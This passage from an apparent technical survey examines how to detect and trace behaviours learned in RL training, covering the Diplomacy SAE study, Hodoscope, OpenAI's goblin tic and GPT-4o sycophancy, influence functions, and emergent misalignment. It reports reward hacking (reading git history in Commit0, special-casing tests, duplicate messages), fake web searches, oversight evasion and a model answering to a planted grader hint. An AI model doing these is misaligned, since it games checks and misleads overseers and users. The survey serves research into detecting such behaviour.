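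The final prompt also asked for 10 to 20 hypotheses about what changed, which encourages the model to supply ten even if only three things changed. *Best Practices*, a guide by the research lab Transluce to its transcript-analysis tool Docent, warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to produce a difference even when there isn't a valid one. It recommends having the model measure each transcript separately, for example by how long the agent explores files, and then plotting the results. Direct comparison is useful for proposing hypotheses but not for validating them.

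### Hypotheses that help a judge but not a person

Yan and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses helped LLM judges tell early text from late text. Three judges saw two 250-token samples, one from the first five steps and one from the last five, and had to say which came later. They answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

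Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. Thirty-two volunteers did the judges' task for 18 of the hypotheses.

| Source of hypotheses | Helped LLM judges | Experts found helpful | Experts found clear | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
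| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% | Not tested |
| Summariser | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |

The experts rated the summariser's hypotheses highest, but only one of the six tested helped volunteers. An expert's opinion that a hypothesis is helpful is therefore weak evidence that anyone can use it. However, the test also put the summariser's hypotheses at a disadvantage because it used snippets of 250 tokens, about 0.5% of a game. That is too little text to show, for example, that France proposed peace in one message and planned an attack in another part of the game.

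The 90% figure is weak evidence that behaviours changed during training, because of how Yan and colleagues chose the samples. To test a hypothesis that a behaviour increased, they took the late sample from snippets where the behaviour was present and the early sample at random. Suppose a behaviour appears in a constant 10% of snippets throughout training. The late sample always shows it and the early one shows it 10% of the time, so a judge who believes the hypothesis and guesses when both samples show the behaviour will be right 95% of the time. The test therefore shows only that a judge can recognise the behaviour. The evidence that the behaviour became more common comes from the correlation, which the summariser's hypotheses don't have.

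Drawing both samples at random avoids this problem but needs far more samples. If the behaviour rose from 10% to 30% of snippets, the same judge would be right only 60% of the time. Yan and colleagues also tried this version, and the average gain in accuracy was about 8 points for the summariser's hypotheses and 7 for SAE features, so the summariser did no worse. They did not report a separate average for grouped features.

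The volunteer study's results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain because its 277 responses were split across 18 hypotheses, with and without the hint, which left about eight for each combination. Accuracy ranged from 100% for the hypothesis that France increasingly wrote of "my territory" and "your domain" to 0% for the hypothesis that trouble with the order-submission tool declined. Overall accuracy without hints was 48%, about chance.

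An unhelpful hint alone does not easily explain an accuracy of 0%. Three of the 18 hypotheses described a behaviour that declined, and volunteers scored 25% or less on all three. They may have picked the sample containing the behaviour as the later one, forgetting that the hint described a decline. In other cases the snippets were at fault. Several pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. *Data Centric Interpretability for LLM Based Multi Agent*, a blog post about the study, suggests that short passages and having only three examples per hypothesis also made the task difficult.

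Yan and colleagues also put ten of the behaviours, with examples, into the prompt of an untrained model playing France, as advice. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a 14.2% gain that they report as significant (p = 0.006). But the paper describes ten games with the advice and ten without, while its t statistic of 2.91 matches what 20 games of each would give. With ten of each, the same means and standard deviations give a t statistic of about 2.06, which just misses significance at the usual 0.05 level. The test also didn't compare this advice with equally long advice from another source, so some of the gain may have come from having any detailed advice.

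### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

One SAE feature that rose during the successful run marked duplicate messages. These could have been predicted from the reward function, which gave a repeated message the same 0.02 as a new one. While inspecting them by hand, Yan and colleagues noticed that the policy had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A second feature tracked these entries and rose together with the first. Simple text matching confirmed both patterns.

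Inspecting the reward function and the record of rewards would not have revealed the duplicate diary entries. Yan and colleagues describe them as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. This is plausible, because writing to the diary and sending a message are both tool calls that contain text, and the same weights produce both. GRPO could also have reinforced the entries directly when they occurred in games that scored well for other reasons. The evidence is a correlation within one run, so testing either explanation would require a new run without the message reward.

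### Telling a failing run from a good one

Yan and colleagues then compared the successful run with the failing one. The two had similar rewards until step 9. At each step, they used a simple classifier to predict from 20 SAE features which run a rollout came from. From step 6 the classifier's AUC was at least 0.8, and after step 9 it was almost perfect.

A single feature, which marked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, accounted for most of this. Only the successful run learned to use the tool, so the features showed a specific fault in the failing run three steps before the rewards diverged. Someone could then have changed the tool's instructions or restarted the run.

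The study does not show that the method would have given this warning in time. The classifier learned to tell these two runs apart using rollouts from the same step of each, which is easier than predicting whether a new run will fail. Any two runs will differ in some features, and with only one failure nobody can tell which differences usually matter. A developer who already suspected the tool could have counted calls to it without an SAE, so the feature was useful for suggesting what to count.

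The whole study covers one environment and two runs, and almost all its evidence is correlational. The imperial persona may come as much from playing France as from RL.

### Mapping what one group does more than another

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare groups of rollouts one action at a time. A language model reduces each tool call to two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out names specific to the project. An embedding model converts these lines into numbers, and software places the actions on a flat map with similar ones close together. The score for group g at a point p on the map is

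Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f(p) over the other groups)

where f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions around that point. A reviewer starts with the areas where the score is highest. The groups can be different models or different versions of a task. The paper did not compare checkpoints, but early and late rollouts from one run could serve as the two groups.

Hodoscope found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite code that the designers removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of commands that read the project's git history, where the original code was still available. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. An LLM judge could have missed this. When Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar command from SWE-bench,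 it classified the command as routine until they also gave it the issue report.

On tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, a reviewer following Hodoscope's ranking would reach a hack at about the fourth action, instead of the 91st if reading at random. On Commit0, the reviewer would reach one at the first action instead of the sixth. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a hack on sight, because a program with fixed rules decided which actions counted as hacks.

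Hodoscope will probably miss a behaviour that is equally common in every group, such as a hack the policy used at the same rate throughout the run. It can also miss a behaviour that occurs in only a few rollouts, because those may not form a visible cluster. It treats each action separately, so patterns across several actions are harder to see. In the Diplomacy run, it might have shown that the policy wrote in its diary more often, but a repeated entry would look much like a new one on the map.

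### Asking questions about a collection of transcripts

Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes how Docent starts from a user's question, such as why one model version does worse than another. To answer that, the agent finds the tasks on which scores fell, compares failed attempts with successful ones, and writes a report that cites the rollouts behind each claim. It can also group failures into categories and subdivide them until each is specific enough to fix.

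The user has to say what counts as a failure, but doesn't need to know the failures in advance. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a typical search, in which a model reads each transcript for a stated behaviour, such as trying to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the answers by cause. Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, also runs user-defined scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. These tools are well suited to following up a finding. Once someone had noticed the duplicate diary entries, Docent could count them at every step. But a user who asked only about failures would probably never learn about the imperial persona, because it wasn't a failure.

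### Comparing the same tasks before and after training

A difference between early and late rollouts can also come from a change in the mix of tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) avoids this by comparing attempts at the same task before and after RL. For each of two coding runs, GPT-5 read 30 such pairs, chose the better attempt and tagged the differences in behaviour. In the main run, the policy generally did more work per task, but in 8 of the 30 pairs it used fewer tool calls or finished sooner. Of 100 shared SWE-bench Verified tasks, 18 went from fail to pass and one from pass to fail, which supports the paper's claim that the new behaviour reflected better skills.

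If a new habit shows up in 5% of pairs, a sample of 30 pairs has a 21% chance of missing it. The tags may also have the problem Transluce describes, since the judge saw both attempts together and had to report differences. The paper partly makes up for this with statistics on about 11,000 rollouts from the main run and 53,000 from the other. These show that conversations kept getting longer after the reward levelled off, which comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown. But the statistics cover only quantities that someone chose to measure.

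*ExpRL* (2026) goes further towards a fixed list of behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4 labels each mathematics rollout for strategies such as casework and habits such as backtracking. The paper then averages the labels for each problem and counts the problems on which each behaviour became more or less common than in the base model. Because the model labels one rollout at a time, it cannot invent differences between a pair. However, this method can report only behaviours on the list. In Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy work, such a list would have caught repetition in diaries only if it had included that behaviour.

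## Tracing a learned behaviour back to the reward that produced it

Yan and colleagues found duplicate diary entries in their Diplomacy run but could not tell whether the reward for sending messages had caused them. To find the cause of a learned behaviour, an investigator has to work backwards from the behaviour to the training signal. The most detailed public account of such a search concerns a learned behaviour involving goblins.

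### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that became noticeable with GPT-5.1, which kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

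A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" one included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

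OpenAI learned where to look from these figures, but they don't show that a reward was the cause. The instructions ask for playful language, which might lead a model to mention more goblins even without any personality training. People who choose Nerdy may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected the training because goblins seemed to become more common from one release to the next.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs saved from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, that signal tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

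That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked mentions during training under both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. As a made-up example, mentions might triple from 3% to 9% of responses with the instructions and from 0.03% to 0.09% without them. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and adding 1.1 to a rare token's score makes it about three times as likely, whatever its starting probability. If training had raised the word's score by a similar amount under all instructions, we would therefore expect mentions to rise by about the same proportion in both conditions.

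OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. The evidence fits that explanation, but it would also fit any other cause that acted under both conditions.

OpenAI says the habit could spread further when developers reuse rollouts as examples for supervised finetuning, because the model can then learn to imitate a tic that RL has rewarded. At this stage OpenAI had a fixed dataset to read. It searched the finetuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

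OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*).

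### Comparing rewards within a task

OpenAI's comparison works for any behaviour that a program can detect, as long as the run saved each reward signal separately. The investigator selects the tasks where some rollouts show the behaviour and others don't. For each task and each signal, they subtract the mean reward of the rollouts without the behaviour from the mean reward of those with it.

Here is an invented example with three tasks, eight rollouts per task and a reward for style:

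| Task | Mean reward with "goblin" | Mean reward without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a memory leak | 0.80 (4 rollouts) | 0.65 (4 rollouts) | +0.15 |
| Plan a week of dinners | 0.60 (2 rollouts) | 0.50 (6 rollouts) | +0.10 |
| Summarise a tax rule | 0.30 (1 rollout) | 0.35 (7 rollouts) | −0.05 |

The average gap within a task is about 0.07. Pooling all 24 rollouts would give 0.20, because goblins appear mostly in tasks where every rollout scores well. The pooled figure is misleading because only gaps within a task affect GRPO's advantages.

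The investigator then repeats the calculation for every other reward signal. If the gaps for a correctness reward are near zero on the same rollouts, the style reward is more likely to have produced the behaviour.

Even a consistent gap in scores does not prove that the reward favours the word itself, because rollouts with goblins may also be funnier or longer. Replacing "goblin" with "fault" in the same responses and scoring them again would test this, as with the paired edits used to probe a reward model before a run. Rollouts from early in the behaviour's rise are the most useful, because once nearly every rollout contains it, few tasks have rollouts without it for comparison.

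OpenAI's post reports that the reward favoured goblins in 76.2% of datasets, but it doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. A reader would need both to judge the comparison. The 76.2% could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 160 out of 210. If the reward had no tendency to favour goblins and each dataset were a coin flip, 16 or more out of 21 would happen about 1.3% of the time, while 160 or more out of 210 would almost never happen. The reward could also have favoured goblins only very slightly in most datasets.

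The post also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures, and it doesn't report an otherwise identical training run without the reward. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped when OpenAI retired Nerdy, but Nerdy had produced two thirds of them, so withdrawing its instructions would have caused a large drop even if the model's weights had stayed the same.

### A new feedback signal

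A year earlier, OpenAI had blamed a reward for a more serious change. In late April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

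A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

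Changing the weights in the total reward can favour a flattering answer over a candid one even if the primary signal stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 0.2 higher, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 for the primary signal and 0.1 for feedback, the candid answer's total reward is higher by 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer's total is higher by 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01. An investigator therefore has to compare answers to the same task on total reward as well as on each signal. If the separate scores were saved, the investigator can also recalculate the totals under the old weights and see whether a different answer scores highest.

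OpenAI's account contains no such comparison. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and all the changes had looked beneficial when tested individually.

OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations had good results but did not measure sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users was also positive. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such trials, so the trial may have partly repeated the reward's error. Some expert testers did say the model felt slightly off.

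### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1 also learned in training to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, is that a bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. This behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour at release.

A bug like this should be easier to confirm than a reward model's bias towards goblins. An investigator can take a finished rollout, add a pointless browser call, and run the reward code on both versions. If the version with the added call earns more, training could have reinforced the call.

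Someone has to notice a behaviour before it can be traced to a reward. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next response. They then search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that this would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release.

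Predicting how common the habit would be was much harder. For GPT-5.4, the method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Anyone who uses simulated conversations to decide which habits to trace could therefore dismiss one that is twenty times as common as predicted.

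### Influence as a dot product

Comparing rewards shows which rollouts training favoured, but not whether reinforcing them would make the behaviour more common, especially under other prompts. Data attribution estimates that effect from the gradients.

Let f(θ) measure the behaviour, for example as the logarithm of the probability that a model with weights θ gives a certain response. If an update moves the weights by a small amount Δθ, then f changes by about ∇f · Δθ. In the plain form of GRPO, rollout oᵢ contributes ηAᵢ∇log π(oᵢ | q) to that movement. Its influence on the behaviour is therefore

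influenceᵢ = η Aᵢ ∇f(θ) · ∇log π(oᵢ | q)

Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇f is (2, −1), and the rollout's gradient is (1, 0.5). The dot product is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. With a step size of 0.01 and an advantage of +1.73, the influence is about 0.026, so the response becomes about 2.6% more likely. With an advantage of −0.58, the same rollout would make it about 0.9% less likely.

A rollout can reinforce a behaviour it doesn't contain. In the Diplomacy run, training on a rollout with duplicate messages might have made duplicate diary entries more likely. Comparing the rewards of rollouts with and without duplicate entries could not reveal this effect.

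Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, applied the idea to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm in which a second network estimates the advantages. They worked mainly with small simulated environments and scored single actions instead of whole rollouts. In one environment, a car on a highway learned to slow down when it was close behind another vehicle, and they examined which training records most influenced this behaviour.

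Early in training, these records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or other actions with a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one being studied. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise. An investigator who has only the final checkpoint and the last rollouts may therefore find no cause for a fully learned behaviour. They need the checkpoints and rollouts from the period when the behaviour was growing.

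Hu and colleagues also found that the records that most harmed the policy's overall performance tended to have inaccurate advantages. In a simple maze where repeated simulation could estimate the true advantage, many of the harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign, so training discouraged good moves and encouraged bad ones.

### What would have happened without the rollout

In supervised finetuning, an influence score can estimate how the model would differ if it were retrained with one text deleted and the others unchanged. In RL, deleting a rollout also changes the later rollouts, because it changes the policy that generates them.

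If an investigator deletes a rollout and retrains on the remaining old ones, the new policy is trained on data it did not generate. Generating new rollouts avoids this, but the result then also reflects chance, because two runs would differ even if nothing were deleted. Separating the effect of one rollout from that noise could take very many runs.

Hu and colleagues therefore limit attribution to a single round of training, in which the policy updates on one batch of data already collected. Within a round, they can also test the attribution scores by removing the records with a negative influence on performance and retraining from the round's starting checkpoint. This consistently produced a better policy than training on the full batch. But they acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning for the whole run.

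*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends attribution to several rounds. It estimates how removing one sample changes the weights, then how that change carries forward, both because later updates start from slightly different weights and because the altered policy collects different data.

To check the estimates, they removed groups of samples from two consecutive rounds of training on simulated robots, then retrained with newly collected data. They measured how well each method's scores ranked the actual effects, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance:

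| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Local influence | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the change in collected data | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF with both routes | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than local influence, but its correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. Local influence can also get the sign wrong. In a lunar-landing game, some samples looked harmful in the short term but helped over a longer period.

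The change in collected data made surprisingly little difference, given that this change is what makes deletion in RL so hard to define. Two rounds may be too few for its effect to build up. Liu and colleagues prove that the relative effect can stay small over many rounds, but their proof assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the deleted sample, and they say the effect could be larger in other settings. When they use their method to choose training data, they look no more than five rounds ahead, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

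### Filtering rollouts by influence

Most tests of these scores measure whether removing low-scoring data improves training. In Hu and colleagues' small environments, filtering each round's data matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while removing data at random made training worse. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion weights to write less toxic text, filtering removed about half of the data, and total training time fell to roughly a quarter.

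Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, tried a similar method on reasoning tasks, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour by how likely the model was to write a set of human-preferred solutions. They scored each rollout by the dot product of its gradient and the gradient that would make those solutions more likely. They then discarded rollouts with negative scores and gave more weight to those with higher scores.

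This significantly improved results in 36 of 45 comparisons. The smallest model answered 46.1% of grade-school maths problems correctly, against 40.3% with ordinary PPO. Discarding half of the rollouts at random did worse than using the scores. However, unlike ordinary PPO, the method also uses the human-preferred solutions during RL, so part of the gain may come from that extra information.

Shu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check the reasoning in rollouts that reached the right answer for faulty steps, nonsense and skipped calculations. Its classifications matched human ones on 93 of 100 rollouts. Flawed reasoning was more common in the rollouts with negative influence scores. A grader that checks only the final answer would have rewarded all of these rollouts, so low influence scores could help an inspector decide which passing rollouts to read.

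Scoring each rollout took about 0.12 seconds with the smallest model. At that speed, scoring the 5.3 million rollouts of a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take about a week on the same hardware, and a model as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take far longer per rollout.

These experiments show that the scores contain useful information about groups of rollouts and overall performance. None of them tests whether the rollouts that score highest for a particular habit, such as mentioning goblins, caused a language model to learn it.

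### Ranking the evidence

A correlation across traffic is the weakest evidence of what caused a behaviour, because users, prompts and topics vary along with it. Comparing rollouts on the same task removes those differences and shows whether the ones with the behaviour got higher rewards, which would lead training to reinforce it.

Influence scores address the harder question of how an update changes behaviour elsewhere. In the goblin case, OpenAI could have measured how rollouts with the Nerdy instructions influenced the probability of "goblin" in responses without those instructions. A clearly positive result would have been more direct evidence of transfer than two mention rates rising together. Influence scores are therefore stronger evidence than a reward comparison in principle, but they predicted the results of retraining on the simulated robots so weakly that a large and consistent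 reward gap is easier to trust.

Retraining without the suspected signal is the strongest test. The investigator starts two sets of runs from the same checkpoint and leaves the signal out of one set. Each set needs several runs because results vary by chance. Zhang's comparison of two test suites had this design, which was practical because the model was small. For a much larger model, a developer could start from a checkpoint saved just before the behaviour began to rise and train only long enough to see whether the behaviour rises again.

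The goblins had two suspected causes, the Nerdy reward and the creature words in the finetuning data. Separating their effects would take four sets of runs, with both causes, only the reward, only the creature words, and neither. OpenAI removed both, so a later model without goblins would not show which one mattered more.

Retraining can also mislead when a behaviour needs several changes at once, as OpenAI suspects of GPT-4o's sycophancy. If the model became sycophantic only when the feedback signal, the memory changes and the fresher data were combined, removing any one of them would prevent it. An investigator who removed only the feedback signal might then conclude that it was the only cause.

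## Why a correct reading of the reward can still mispredict the model

An investigator can work out exactly which behaviour a reward favours, and even confirm it by retraining, but still be wrong about how the model will behave elsewhere. Training scores only the policy's attempts at the training tasks. If D is the set of those tasks and r(x, y) is the reward for response y to task x, then training tries to raise

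J(π) = average over the tasks x in D of E[r(x, y)]

where E is an average over the responses y that the policy π writes to x. The formula contains nothing about tasks outside D. Two policies that respond identically on D and differently elsewhere have the same J, and their rollouts and rewards on D look the same. Which of the two a run produces depends on the starting weights, the prompts and the update algorithm.

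Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot supply the right label for every response. Even with those labels, an investigator would know only how the policy behaves on D.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an early demonstration in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

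The reward function was correct, and every rewarded attempt reached the coin. Someone who read the level design could have noticed that the coin was always at the end of the level, but this would not have told them whether the agent would learn to pursue the coin or the end of the level.

Varying the levels mostly solved the problem, and the error became rarer as the researchers randomized the coin's position more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later replication, found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But CoinRun had one obvious coincidence to remove. In a coding environment, reward may coincide with short patches, confident comments or a particular file layout, and a designer is unlikely to think of every such coincidence.

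### Hacks that spread beyond coding

A language model's behaviour outside its training tasks can be much worse than a game agent running past a coin. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that after a model learned to hack coding tasks, it also misbehaved in other settings. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour after narrow training *emergent misalignment*. Someone who inspected the coding environments could have found the hacks and predicted more of them, but would not have learned about the misbehaviour elsewhere from the grader's code.

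MacDiarmid and colleagues greatly reduced the spread from the hack to other misbehavior by changing only how the prompt framed the hack. In their method, *inoculation prompting*, the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable for the task. The prompt matters because it is the q in the update's gradient, ∇ log π(o | q). Replacing q with a prompt q′ that permits the hack changes the gradient, even if the rollout and its advantage stay the same. A plausible explanation is that hacking is a way of following instructions when the prompt permits it, while rewarding the same rollout without that permission may strengthen a more general tendency to cheat. The formula shows only that the two updates differ, not how each one affects the model's behavior.

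*Supervised Finetuning on Low-Harm Reward Hacking Generalises* describes a smaller experiment in which finetuning models to hack tasks where hacking causes minor harm raised successful hacking on tasks where it causes serious harm from 28% to 78%. Finetuning only on tasks without oversight also raised successful hacking on tasks where the model had to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have partly learned to recognise the format. Because this was supervised finetuning, the investigator had a dataset to read, but could not have predicted the 78% figure from reading it.

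How far exploits generalise also depends on the model. When EleutherAI finetuned models on one set of coding exploits, Qwen 3 models became significantly better at exploits outside that set only if the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily. An inspector could not have predicted this difference from the training exploits alone.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a training method that relies on the effect of prompts. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the update treats them as responses to a prompt that permits it. For example, the model might write code after being told not to special-case the tests, then be updated as if the prompt had allowed it. This kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions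 or flatter users, even though the training signal mistakenly favoured these behaviours.

In the discussion under *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, a forum post on the method, a reader pointed out that in one GRPO run with a strong monitor, the method left both the training reward and the true reward lower than standard training did. The author agreed that the method can slow learning, but replied that reward still rose more than under regularisation (a penalty on straying from the starting model, for instance) strong enough to prevent the gaming. The recontextualized and standard runs used the same reward, so an auditor trying to predict how they would differ needs the prompts used in the update, which may not be the ones that produced the rollouts.

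### Honest solutions that taught hacking

Changing the prompts in the opposite direction can teach a model to hack even when the training data contains no hacks. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with coding problems that each came with one incorrect test case. To pass every test, a solution had to special-case the incorrect one. The researchers took four steps:

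1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest solutions, which they checked with an LLM judge and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the instruction to hack from the prompts.
4. They finetuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples with the new prompts.

The finetuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, finetuning on honest solutions reduced hacking, as one would expect.

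The likely cause is the reasoning before the honest code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. With the instruction gone, the model learned to think about the tests without being told to, which probably made hacks more likely. An inspector who read only the final code would have found nothing wrong. Reading the reasoning would have helped, but when one of the researchers read ten random examples, only two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

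The effect on hacking also depended on the starting model. Finetuning on honest solutions from GPT-4o-mini increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

This experiment used supervised finetuning on one kind of coding problem, and the researchers say its mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. In ordinary RL, the policy writes its rollouts and receives its updates under the same prompt. But every token shares its rollout's advantage, so even with a grader that caught every hack, RL would still reinforce reasoning about hacks whenever an honest answer followed. It is unknown whether this would outweigh the reward for honest answers. Commenters suggested finetuning on the code without the reasoning to show how much the reasoning matters.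 The researchers agreed this would be valuable but had not done it.

### Rewards with no information about the answer

Reading a grader can also lead an investigator to predict too little change. If a grader gives out rewards at random, the obvious prediction is that the policy will learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several graders and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

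| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance | +21.4 |
| The required answer format, right or wrong | +13.8 |

GRPO's clipping can explain why random rewards have any effect. With a typical clipping limit of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it passes 1.2 times its value when the rollout was sampled, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

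Random rewards push each token's probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel while ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled, stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping leaves only the upward pushes when ρ falls below 0.8, and only the downward ones when it rises above 1.2. A token that started at 90% can never reach a ρ of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 108%, so it can get the upward correction but never the downward one. A token that started at 10% can get both. Over many updates, this favours whatever the policy already does most. Like any effect of clipping, it disappears when every update uses fresh rollouts.

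Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code, even though it could not run the code. Under spurious rewards, the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that this share also correlated with accuracy during training.

More frequent use of code probably does not explain the whole gain. Even if every response ended up using code, the share using it would have risen by only 35 percentage points, so responses with code would have to be correct 61 points more often than the others to produce the full 21.4-point gain. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since rewarding the format alone raised accuracy by 13.8 points. The wrong-answer reward may also work partly through formatting, because a response can match the wrong answer only if the grader can find an answer in it.

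Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baseline used in such comparisons. They argue that an RL-trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. If the examples alone produce much of the gain, RL has mostly changed how the model presents its answers.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers, and locates the layers involved. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. This definition is too broad because it would also include problems the model learned to solve by using code more often.

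*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found no overlap between its training data and the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is some evidence against contamination in its experiments, but the list may be incomplete, and the test problems could still be contaminated even if the training problems are not. The paper also found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. This fits with Shao and colleagues' account, because a policy's entropy falls as it does more of what it already did most.

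The gains often disappeared in other model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so the prediction from reading the random grader was roughly right for some models but badly wrong for Qwen2.5-Math. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing RL methods on several model families. Rising accuracy during a run is also weak evidence that its grader works.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

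The hidden-objective model that Marks and colleagues built had learned to do whatever it believed graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in models that nobody had deliberately trained to have it. In one example, they asked a late checkpoint from an RL run for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

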